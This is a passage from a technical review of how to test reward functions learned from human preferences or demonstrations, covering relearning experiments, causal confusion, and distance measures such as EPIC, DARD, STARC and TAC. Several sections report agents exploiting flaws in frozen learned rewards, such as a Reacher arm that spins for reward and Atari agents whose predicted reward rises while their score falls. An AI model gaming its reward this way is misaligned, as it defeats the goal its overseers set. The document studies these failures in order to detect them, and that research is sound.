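Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already trained new agents on frozen rewards in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their method learned to play nine Atari games from recorded human play and up to 6,800 comparisons. For each game, they froze the reward from the most successful run and trained an agent on it from scratch.

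The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained in the normal way, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. It found behaviours for which the learned reward was too high, so its predicted reward kept rising while its game score fell sharply.

Such a loophole doesn't last during normal training. Once the sampler exploits it often enough, the teacher sees clips of the behaviour and prefers other clips. The next version of the reward then gives the behaviour a lower value. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score dip while the predicted reward rose, but they found lasting exploitation only when they froze the feedback. They conclude that a person should keep giving feedback throughout training.

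The sampler's score is therefore an imperfect test of the reward itself, because it partly measures the teacher's ability to make corrections. Those corrections also cover only the loopholes that this sampler found, and a relearner may find others. Opryshko and colleagues saw the same pattern in one run with a frozen reward on Ant.

### An accurate reward that teaches an arm to spin

A learned reward can predict a teacher's choices almost perfectly and still train a useless agent. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this on Reacher and on two simulated care tasks, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They recorded an expert with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and a simulated teacher ranked the recordings by the oracle reward. The reward network learned from 52,326 comparisons. They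 then tested the network on pairs of new recordings and trained agents on its reward, with three runs per task.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the recordings, higher joint speeds came with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. If the weight is 0.01 and the recorded speeds never exceed 5, speed adds at most 0.05 to the reward per step in the recordings. But an arm that spins at 100 gets an extra 1 per step, which can outweigh the rest of the reward.

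In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned that a smaller signed distance is better, when it should have used the absolute distance. Under that reward, a spoon behind the patient's head scores higher than one at the mouth.

Tien and colleagues ruled out bad training as the cause by also scoring the oracle-trained agents with the learned reward. On Reacher, these agents got only 3.4, while the spinning agents got 45.0. The spinning agents had therefore maximised the learned reward very well, but that reward was wrong. Anyone with an oracle can run this check, since the comparison agent already exists.

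*Causal confusion* means mistaking something that merely accompanies the goal for the goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning, and discusses a related problem called goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and agents confused getting the coin with running to the right. Those agents had trained on the correct reward, so the confusion arose in the policy, whereas the Reacher arm's policy did what its reward favoured.

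Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- Removing inputs that don't affect the oracle reward, such as Reacher's joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the agents. The more of these inputs remained, the worse the agents did.
- Errors in the labels harmed the agents while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse agents than networks with 98.5%.
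- Hiding the food from the feeding robot's reward network reduced the success rate from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the oracle reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food.
- Larger reward networks didn't reliably help.

The first result matters for the 2 m/s goal because that goal depends on only one of HalfCheetah's 17 observations. The learned reward function could mistakenly link reward to any of the other 16 or to any of the six torques.

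The teacher in these experiments never saw a clip of spinning, because all the comparisons came from recordings made beforehand. In the 2017 loop, spinning would soon have appeared in the clips, and the teacher could have rated it lower. The results therefore give reason for caution about using prediction accuracy as a test and about using rewards that nobody corrects after training begins.

### Why a small average error is not enough

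The Reacher result has a general mathematical explanation. Let $D$ be the mix of states and actions in the data, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward on that mix:

$$\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\big|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big|$$

Suppose there are finitely many combinations of state and action, and each makes up at least a share $p$ of the data. No single error can then exceed $\varepsilon/p$, because it alone would push the average above $\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps without discounting, the learned and oracle returns of any policy differ by at most $H\varepsilon/p$. A policy that is best by the learned reward may be overrated by that much, and the truly best policy underrated by as much, so

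$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2H\varepsilon}{p}$$

A low enough error therefore does guarantee low regret, but how low it must be depends on the rarest behaviour in the data.

Suppose a cheetah runs at 2 metres per second in 99.9% of the data and stands still in the other 0.1%. The learned reward matches the oracle exactly at 2 metres per second, but gives +1 for standing still, where the oracle gives −2. Its average error on this data is only 0.003. An agent that maximises this reward will stand still and get an oracle return of −2,000 over 1,000 steps, instead of roughly 0.

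Overrating standing still by 2 makes it score as high as the right speed, so the average error would have to be below 0.002 to rule this out. If standing still made up only 0.001% of the data, the error would have to be below 0.00002. For any nonzero error an experimenter accepts, there is a dataset on which a reward with that error can produce the worst of these behaviours.

Comparisons have the same problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with four options, where the fourth is best. The data contain comparisons between options 1 and 2, but only one between options 2 and 3. Option 2 is worth 1 less than option 3, so a Bradley-Terry teacher gets that comparison wrong 27% of the time. When this happens, the reward that best fits the data can make option 1 or 2 look best. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however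 many times the teacher compares options 1 and 2. With a pessimistic method, like those used in offline training, the loss shrinks to zero.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that a cautious method of this kind can learn to do as well as any policy that the data cover, and that some such coverage is necessary. Caution is harder to achieve in practice. When Tien and colleagues penalised agents for moving away from the recorded behaviour, the agents also exploited the penalty term and did even worse.

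### Changing the body or the maze

A relearner usually has the same body and environment as the sampler. A stricter test changes them, which also checks whether the learned reward can be reused elsewhere, one of the main reasons to learn a reward.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained an expert on a hidden oracle reward and recorded its demonstrations. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to tell the expert from the agent, as GAIL does, but structures the classifier so that a reusable reward can be extracted. They then froze that reward and trained a new agent on it in a changed environment.

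In one test, an ant learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled two of its legs. In the other, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around the left end of a wall, and the experimenters then moved the opening to the right. The table compares scores for the damaged ant with those from a separate test on an ordinary ant. Each score is an average of five runs.

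| Method | Ordinary ant | Damaged ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1,359 | −59 |
| AIRL, reward depends only on the state | 1,089 | 130 |
| Trained on the oracle reward | 1,538 | 316 |

GAIL scored higher than AIRL on the ordinary ant but much lower on the damaged one. The comparison is slightly uneven because GAIL yields no reusable reward, so the damaged ant ran GAIL's old policy, while the AIRL agent could train again. That agent learned to turn around and crawl on its two working legs. Its normalised return was still only 0.41, so the learned reward was useful but far from equivalent to the oracle. In the maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action favoured the old route, which was now blocked.

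Theory explains why the action matters. Adding a *shaping* term to a reward doesn't change which policy is best:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Demonstrations from one environment are therefore not enough to tell $r$ from $\hat r$. If the network's only inputs are the state and the action, it has to predict the next state using the old physics. When the physics changes, the shaping term no longer cancels out and can favour the wrong behaviour.

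The optimal advantage, which a network tends to learn if people judge clips by regret, is an extreme case. The cheetah in the earlier example can change its speed by at most 0.5 m/s at each step. If its reward is the optimal advantage for the 2 m/s goal, the best action earns 0 and all others earn less. Suppose its motors become three times as strong but the reward stays the same. A full push from rest now takes the cheetah to 1.5 m/s. The reward still favours a full push at that speed, because it was the best action for the old body, but it takes the new one to 3 m/s. The reward then favours a full brake, which brings the cheetah back to 1.5 m/s, and the cycle repeats. The cheetah earns the highest possible learned reward at every step but loses an average of 0.75 points of oracle reward per step.

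A reward that depends only on speed wouldn't have this problem. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only learned reward that gives the right behaviour in one environment also gives it in any other, subject to a condition on how the states connect. However, on HalfCheetah with an unchanged body, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward, compared with 1,840 when the reward could also depend on the action. HalfCheetah's default reward includes a torque penalty, which a state-only reward cannot include.

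*f-IRL* (2020) ran AIRL with Fu and colleagues' code for the ant, but its results fell short of the published performance, so it reports the original numbers instead. With *f-IRL*'s own method, the damaged ant also learned to crawl, using its disabled legs as supports.

Demonstrations from several environments also help separate the reward from the physics. These demonstrations are hard to collect, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to choose the environments that will most reduce uncertainty about the reward. It also proves how many demonstrations are enough for the reward to transfer to any dynamics.

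*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards learned from simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. The researchers froze each reward, changed the physics and trained new agents. In gridworlds, they made a growing share of the agent's moves random. In Acrobot, a double pendulum, they changed the relative lengths of the two links. In Lunar Lander, they increased gravity and wind. They didn't test any MuJoCo robots.

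Rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback were generally more robust than those learned from one kind, and more robust than a policy that copied the demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, a reward learned from demonstrations alone was also robust. The copied policy, like GAIL's ant, was not retrained, so it would have been at a disadvantage even against an agent trained on a mediocre reward.

The scores also mix two effects. A score of 100 is the performance of an agent trained on the oracle reward under the original physics, so a drop to 60 could mean that the reward transferred badly or that landing in a strong wind is harder. Training an agent on the oracle reward in each changed environment would separate the two effects. Fu and colleagues had such an agent for the damaged ant. Its best score was 316, so most of the drop from 1,538 had nothing to do with the learned reward.

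### Probing a reward with altered scenes

An experimenter can also alter a scene and see what reward the learned function assigns it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell did this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), using a gridworld where a goal block appears in one of two corners and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. They trained a network directly on the true rewards from an expert's runs, which should be easier than learning from comparisons.

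The network's output depended almost entirely on the image after each move. Since the agent covers the block when it reaches it, they guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. They built scenes to test this:

| Scene | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | About 0 |
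| Many goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | Negative |

The guess was right, but adding a second goal block did not ruin the reward. In a world with two blocks, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. The network gave about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less for everything else, so reaching a block was still the best thing to do.

Inspecting reward values directly can therefore exaggerate a fault. Training a new agent on the learned reward measures the fault's practical effect, but only in the environments used for training. Michaud and colleagues imagine an environment with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and get a true return of zero. Neither of the environments they trained in would have revealed this failure.

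They found a similar fault in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network had learned to rely on the score display. Christiano and colleagues had covered the display because they feared this would happen. Without the display, the learned reward became very noisy. An agent trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

### When a working policy is enough

Someone who only wants a robot to do a backflip may not care whether the reward could train a second robot. McKinney and colleagues accept that a user who needs only a passable policy in the exact training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. They argue that such a method is really learning a policy, with the reward as a training aid.

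For that user, the sampler's oracle return is the right thing to measure, because the sampler is what they will use. This holds as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same and nobody plans to train the policy further without a teacher. A policy can fail when the robot's body changes, as GAIL's did with the ant. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the more general point that copied policies work where they were trained but not after a large change. The sampler's return is also not enough if the user later wants a larger network or a better training algorithm, since a stronger agent may find loopholes in the reward that the sampler missed.

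A user can sometimes use both the learned reward and the policy left over from reward learning. *DrS* (2024), which learns reusable rewards for tasks with several stages, mostly judges them by training new agents from scratch. It also trained the leftover policy further on new tasks. The learned reward worked best for this, slightly better than a hand-designed one. A reward that can't train an agent from scratch might still improve one that already has the basic skills, and a test that only trains new agents from scratch would miss that.

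A relearning test needs more training runs but no new labels. A user who is happy with the sampler today can save the reward network and the labelled clips, then run the test when the robot changes.

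## Comparing the learned reward with the oracle without training an agent

Training a new agent on the finished reward is slow, and if the agent fails, the experimenter has to work out whether the reward or the training caused the failure. A test with a hidden oracle allows a quicker check, because the experimenter has both reward functions and can compare their values directly.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) argues that comparing reward functions directly can also find errors that testing a trained agent would miss. Suppose a robot can reach three places, and its user prefers A to B and B to C. A robot trained on a reward that ranks them A, C, B still goes to A, so it scores perfectly. If something later blocks the way to A, the robot will go to C, the worst of the three.

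### Why the average difference is a poor measure

The average difference between two rewards can be misleading about whether they rank behaviour the same way. For the 2 m/s goal, the oracle reward is $r=-|v-2|$. Suppose the learned reward is $3r+5$. Over $k$ steps, its total is three times the oracle's total plus $5k$, so it ranks all behaviour of equal length exactly as the oracle does. But on segment A, with speeds of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 m/s, the two rewards differ by an average of 4.3 per step. A constant reward of −0.5 differs from the oracle by an average of only 0.17 per step on the same segment, although it does not depend on speed.

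A learned reward can also differ very little from the oracle and still rank all policies in the opposite order. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward multiplied by 0.001 and the same reward multiplied by −0.001, which are almost equal everywhere.

Shaping causes a further problem because it can change the reward at every step by any amount without changing the best policy. Over a whole run, all but two of the added terms cancel. One depends on the starting state, which the policy can't affect, and the other depends on the final state and shrinks towards zero in a long run because of discounting.

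### How EPIC removes harmless differences

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores all these harmless changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The calculation starts by putting each reward into a canonical form, which removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. The expectation contains the average reward for leaving the new state $s'$, the average for leaving the old state $s$, and the overall average. If shaping raises the reward for leaving a state, it raises that state's average equally, so subtracting the average cancels the shaping.

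For example, suppose a cheetah can move only at 1 or 2 metres per second, can switch speeds in one step, and earns the oracle reward for its new speed. The learned reward is the oracle reward plus shaping, with $\Phi=0$ at 1 m/s, $\Phi=10$ at 2 m/s and $\gamma=0.9$.

| Change in speed | Oracle reward | Learned reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 9 | 0.5 |
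| 2 → 1 | −1 | −11 | −0.5 |
| 2 → 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

The learned reward averages 4 for steps that start at 1 m/s, −6 for steps that start at 2 m/s, and −1 overall. So the canonical value for the step from 1 to 2 m/s is $9+0.9(-6)-4-0.9(-1)=0.5$.

The remaining step compares the two canonical forms on a sample of transitions, using their Pearson correlation $\rho$:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

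Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change its correlation with another reward, so $3r+5$ has a distance of 0 from $r$. In the table, the raw rewards have a correlation of 0.71, but their canonical forms have a correlation of 1 and therefore a distance of 0. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, a correlation of 0 gives a distance of 0.71, and a perfectly reversed reward gives a distance of 1.

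Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, which here is the oracle return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward:

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16\,K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(r,\hat r)$$

The norm $\lVert r\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the oracle reward. $K$ depends on how well the sample covers what the two best policies do. If some transition is ten times as common under one of these policies as it is in the sample, $K$ is at least 10. The bound holds even if the physics changes, as long as the sample still covers the new behaviour.

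The guarantee is weak in practice, so EPIC is more useful as a measurement than as a guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$, a distance of 0.1 and the best possible $K$ of 1, the guarantee allows a loss of 160 times the size of the reward. An agent that earned a reward of that size at every step would have a discounted return of only 100 times that size.

Comparing rewards without training an agent is quick. On a simple task, a reduced version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training agents on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

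### The distance depends on the sample

EPIC compares the rewards only on the transitions in the sample. The next table shows how much the choice of sample matters for the 2 m/s goal. It compares the oracle with a learned reward that equals speed, assuming that each listed speed is equally common and that both rewards depend only on the speed after the step.

| Speeds in the sample (m/s) | Correlation | EPIC distance |
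|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −1 | 1 |

The same two functions can look identical, unrelated or opposite depending on which behavior the experimenter samples. An untrained cheetah barely moves, so an experimenter who sampled only its behavior would conclude that "faster is better" matched the oracle perfectly.

Gleave and colleagues recommend comparing rewards on a broad sample of plausible transitions. They used random actions to compare their own hand-written HalfCheetah and Hopper rewards. On Hopper, the EPIC distance between every running reward and every reward based on OpenAI's backflip formula was about 0.71, which means the two kinds of reward had almost no correlation on that sample. A simpler distance, based on the correlation between whole-episode returns, was smaller when the running and flipping rewards favoured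 the same direction, a pattern that did not appear in the EPIC distances. But this simpler distance can be misleading when episodes start in different states, because shaping then adds a different amount to each return. In one test, it was 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

### Five rewards in a MuJoCo maze

The main experiment used Fu and colleagues' maze, where a point has to get around a wall. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from data that the oracle helped produce. They trained one network to predict the oracle's values directly and another on comparisons. They learned the other two by applying AIRL to an expert's demonstrations. They also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to defeat the distance measures. It equals the oracle everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where its reward is higher than at the goal.

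They measured each reward's distance from the oracle on three samples: random movement, an expert's runs, and runs that switched between the two. They then trained nine agents on each reward in the original maze and nine in a maze with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | Return, same maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
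| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Direct prediction | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separated the good learned rewards from the bad ones on every sample. Both AIRL rewards were bad, but the samplers trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the oracle, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. EPIC revealed it without training a new agent on either reward. Fu and colleagues had made state-only AIRL work in this kind of maze, so the failure may be due to the implementation rather than the method.

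Distance was less useful for choosing between the two good rewards. The reward learned by direct prediction was closer to the oracle on every sample, but when the wall was moved, agents trained on the comparison reward did clearly better, and they also beat agents trained on the oracle itself. The evidence that distance predicts performance therefore comes mostly from the gap between two good rewards and two very bad ones. However, Gleave and colleagues also found that distance and regret fell together while the rewards were still being learned.

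A poor sample can hide a fault in a reward. Mirage looked almost perfect on the expert's runs because the expert never goes near the spot where Mirage gives too much reward. The fault showed up only in the mixed sample, which got past the wall and then wandered. A sample can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined random movement to a tiny square away from the goal, the distance for direct prediction rose to 0.71, worse than the 0.56 for one of the AIRL rewards.

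### Rewards for impossible movements

EPIC's canonical form pairs every sampled state with every other, whether or not the robot could get from one to the other in a single step. For a cheetah, this could include going from a standstill to 10 metres per second within a twentieth of a second. A reward formula gives a sensible value for such a jump, but a network trained without any examples of one may output anything.

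Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, show that these arbitrary values can make EPIC useless for learned rewards. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the physics:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$S'$ is now a state the robot could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The last term still pairs $S'$ with $S''$, which doesn't directly follow from it, but the two states are close together. Everything else works as in EPIC. In simulated tests with several moving agents and with a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents significantly better than the measures it was compared with.

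However, DARD needs a model of the physics and is tied to it, whereas EPIC is meant to hold for any physics. In MuJoCo the simulator serves as the model, because the experimenter can put the robot in any state and simulate one step. EPIC's problem with impossible transitions is also milder for reward networks of the 2017 kind, whose only inputs are the current observation and action. Since the next state isn't an input, EPIC can't test these networks on an impossible jump, only on an unusual action for a given state.

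### What STARC guarantees

Skalse and colleagues went further and asked when a small distance guarantees a good result, and when a good result requires a small distance. Their STARC metrics (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) also put each reward into a standard form, divide out its scale and measure the gap. One of their standard forms is

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

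where $V^\pi$ is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as random movement, under the reward $R$. The result says how much better or worse action $a$ is than what the fixed policy would do on average. It uses only next states that can actually occur.

Write $J$ for a policy's expected oracle return, and suppose the learned reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ can't cost more than a fixed multiple of the distance $d$:

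$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J-\min_\pi J\big)\,d(r,\hat r)$$

The constant $U$ doesn't depend on the rewards. They also prove that some such switch always causes a loss of at least another fixed multiple of $d$. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

EPIC has no guarantee of this form. Its bound on the loss grows with the size of the reward, while the STARC bound grows with the gap between the best and worst policies. If an oracle has large values that make little difference to which policy is best, EPIC's bound can exceed that gap.

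To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.78 for DARD and 0.86 for the corresponding STARC metric. Changing how EPIC scales the rewards and measures the gap between them had a larger effect, reducing its correlation to 0.05.

The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, which no MuJoCo robot has. Skalse and colleagues therefore tested one metric on Reacher with hand-written rewards. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the oracle was 0.90 for a shaped copy of it, 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the oracle reversed. The order is right, but the shaped copy should have scored 0. Sampling noise can only add to the estimate, which inflates small distances.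 An experimenter could use these distances to rank several learned rewards for a robot, but couldn't use them in the regret bound.

### Comparing how rewards rank whole runs

It is also possible to skip individual steps and check whether the two rewards put whole trajectories in the same order. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which comes from a 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues. It is Kendall's rank correlation between the two orders, for trajectories with the same starting state. If there are no ties,

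$$\text{TAC}=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories, $C$ is the number of pairs that both rewards put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A TAC of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete reversal. A TAC of 0.8 means that the rewards agree on 90% of pairs.

Four cheetah runs of 1,000 steps illustrate the comparison for the 2 m/s goal. The last three columns give each run's rank under three possible learned rewards.

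| Run | Oracle return | Reward P | Reward Q | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 2 m/s | 0 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Holds 1 m/s | −1,000 | 2nd | 1st | 4th |
| Holds 3.5 m/s | −1,500 | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |
| Holds 4 m/s | −2,000 | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| TAC | | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

P and Q each get one of the six pairs wrong, so each has a TAC of $(5-1)/6$. But P's mistake is harmless because it concerns two runs that a well-trained agent would avoid, whereas an agent trained on Q would settle at the wrong speed.

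*Regret@1* measures this difference as the oracle return of the best run minus the oracle return of the run that the learned reward ranks first. It is 0 for P, 1,000 for Q and 2,000 for speed. Regret@k instead uses the best of the learned reward's top $k$ runs. Regret@1 depends only on which run is ranked first, so a poor reward that happens to put the best run there still gets a regret of 0.

### TAC as a replacement for training

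Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used TAC as their main test. In their method, EARS, language models propose features for a reward, and the method learns the features' weights from preferences between imagined outcomes, without running the environment. They tested it on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. To compute TAC, they saved 500 trajectories from agents at various stages of training on the oracle.

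They chose not to train agents on the learned rewards because training takes a lot of computation in these environments, where an insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, and finding a truly optimal policy is infeasible. They also argue that TAC checks how a reward ranks all the trajectories, while a trained agent's score reflects only the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. They wanted a reward that agrees with the oracle, whether or not it is easy to train on.

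In one insulin task, a language model labelled preferences using a realistic written description. The resulting rewards had an average TAC of 0.85, which means they agreed with the oracle on about 92% of trajectory pairs. When a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description, the TAC was 0.27, or agreement on about 64% of pairs. The tests with oracle-generated preferences are less convincing. The oracle couldn't evaluate imagined outcomes, so a substitute was fitted to its ranking of the same 500 trajectories later used for scoring.

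The larger concern is that agents trained on the oracle produced all the trajectories, so the trajectories don't include what an agent might do to exploit a mistake in the learned reward. In Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiment, the learned reward ordered 96.6% of new pairs correctly, which corresponds to a TAC of about 0.93, but agents trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time. The argument that TAC measures more than the top-ranked behaviour is sound only if the sample contains the behaviour that the learned reward would rank highest.

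### A check on MuJoCo walkers and runners

*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score alongside training results. The method turns a written instruction, such as "run fast clean like a human", into a goal state inside a learned simulation of the robot. Its reward increases as the predicted number of steps to that state decreases. The paper compares this reward with four other automatic rewards on robots from the DeepMind Control Suite.

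They call one of their scores a rank correlation, but their formula computes an ordinary correlation between learned and oracle returns. The table gives averages over the seven tasks for which they report these scores. The last column averages the trained agents' results on the same tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert.

| Reward | Correlation of returns | Regret@1 | Trained agents |
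|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| GenRL | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| GenRL with predicted steps | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| FOUNDER without predicted steps | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

On average, the scores correctly identify the best and worst rewards. The worst one rewards similarity to the goal state instead of closeness in time, and agents trained on it learned to run on the spot. Both scores rank GenRL and WM-CLIP in the wrong order.

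The relationship is less clear on individual tasks. Across all 35 combinations of reward and task, the correlation between the first score and the trained agents' results is 0.42. For Regret@1 it is −0.59, where negative is better. In some combinations, the agents did well even though the learned reward correlated negatively with the oracle. When a stick figure had to walk, GenRL's reward had a correlation of −0.46 with the oracle, but its agents reached 0.83. When a two-legged robot had to stand, FOUNDER's reward had a correlation of −0.11, but its agents matched the expert.

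Wang and colleagues computed these scores on trajectories recorded while the agents were training on the rewards, so the scores weren't predictions made in advance either. The sample is unusually relevant because it includes behaviour the rewards encouraged, but an experimenter who wants to avoid training wouldn't have it.

### A direct test on a real robot arm

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested whether an experimenter can use such scores to choose a reward. They started with Robometer, a general model that watches a robot and estimates its progress on a task. They adapted it in four ways, using recordings of failures from guided robot movements, a robot's own attempts, human hands or a simulation. They then used each of the five models to train a real arm on three tasks (removing a lid, pouring from a cup and stacking cups), which gave 15 combinations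 of reward and task.

For the offline scores, people graded 250 recorded attempts by two other robot policies. One score measured how well each model ranked the attempts, using Kendall's correlation as TAC does, and the other measured how well it told success from failure. The ranking score correlated at 0.40 with the arm's success rate after training ($p=0.14$), and the success-detection score at 0.24 ($p=0.39$).

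The original Robometer on cup stacking was the only combination with both a poor offline score and a poor success rate after training. It gave about half the maximum reward before any cup had moved, and training on it reduced the arm's success rate from 45% to 5%. Checking the offline scores would have exposed this broken reward. Among the other combinations, a better offline score didn't reliably mean a better result after training.

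The study could have missed a real relationship, for several reasons:

- With 15 combinations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the usual 5% level.
- Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so a true rate of 60% would often come out as 50% or 70%.
- The experimenters had used the offline scores to choose how much data each adapted model received. This removed the weaker versions and left less variation to predict.
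- During training, the arm also received a human judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded, which could partly make up for a poor reward.

The result shows that a modest lead in offline scores is a poor reason to choose one reward over another, though it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative.

### How far this applies to locomotion

The arm started from a policy that could already do some of the tasks, and training only steered it. A MuJoCo runner usually starts from random movement and has no human to confirm success, so it depends much more on the learned reward. That should make a good measure of the reward more predictive. But a runner also explores more widely, so it is more likely to find behaviour that the sample didn't cover.

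The difficulty of ranking good rewards seems to carry over. In the point maze, the one of the two good rewards that was closer to the oracle produced worse agents after the wall moved, and GenRL and WM-CLIP were ranked in the wrong order on the Control Suite.

The ability of offline scores to catch broken rewards carries over less well to locomotion, where a bad score can be a false alarm. For example, Metz and colleagues' Humanoid agents did well with rewards that correlated poorly with the oracle, but standing still already earns most of the return on that task. If the offline score is bad and the trained agent does well, either the score or the task could be misleading, so the experimenter should run the constant-reward control.

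For a new goal such as running at 2 m/s, the most useful precaution is to compute the distance separately on several samples: random movement, the comparison agent at different stages, an agent trained on the default reward, and the clips from the sampler. The agent trained on the default reward adds fast running, which the other samples may lack. If the distance varies greatly between samples, as it did for Mirage, the lowest value is not evidence that the reward is good. These samples may all miss the behaviour that the learned reward overrates most, and the surest way to find it is still to train an agent on that reward.
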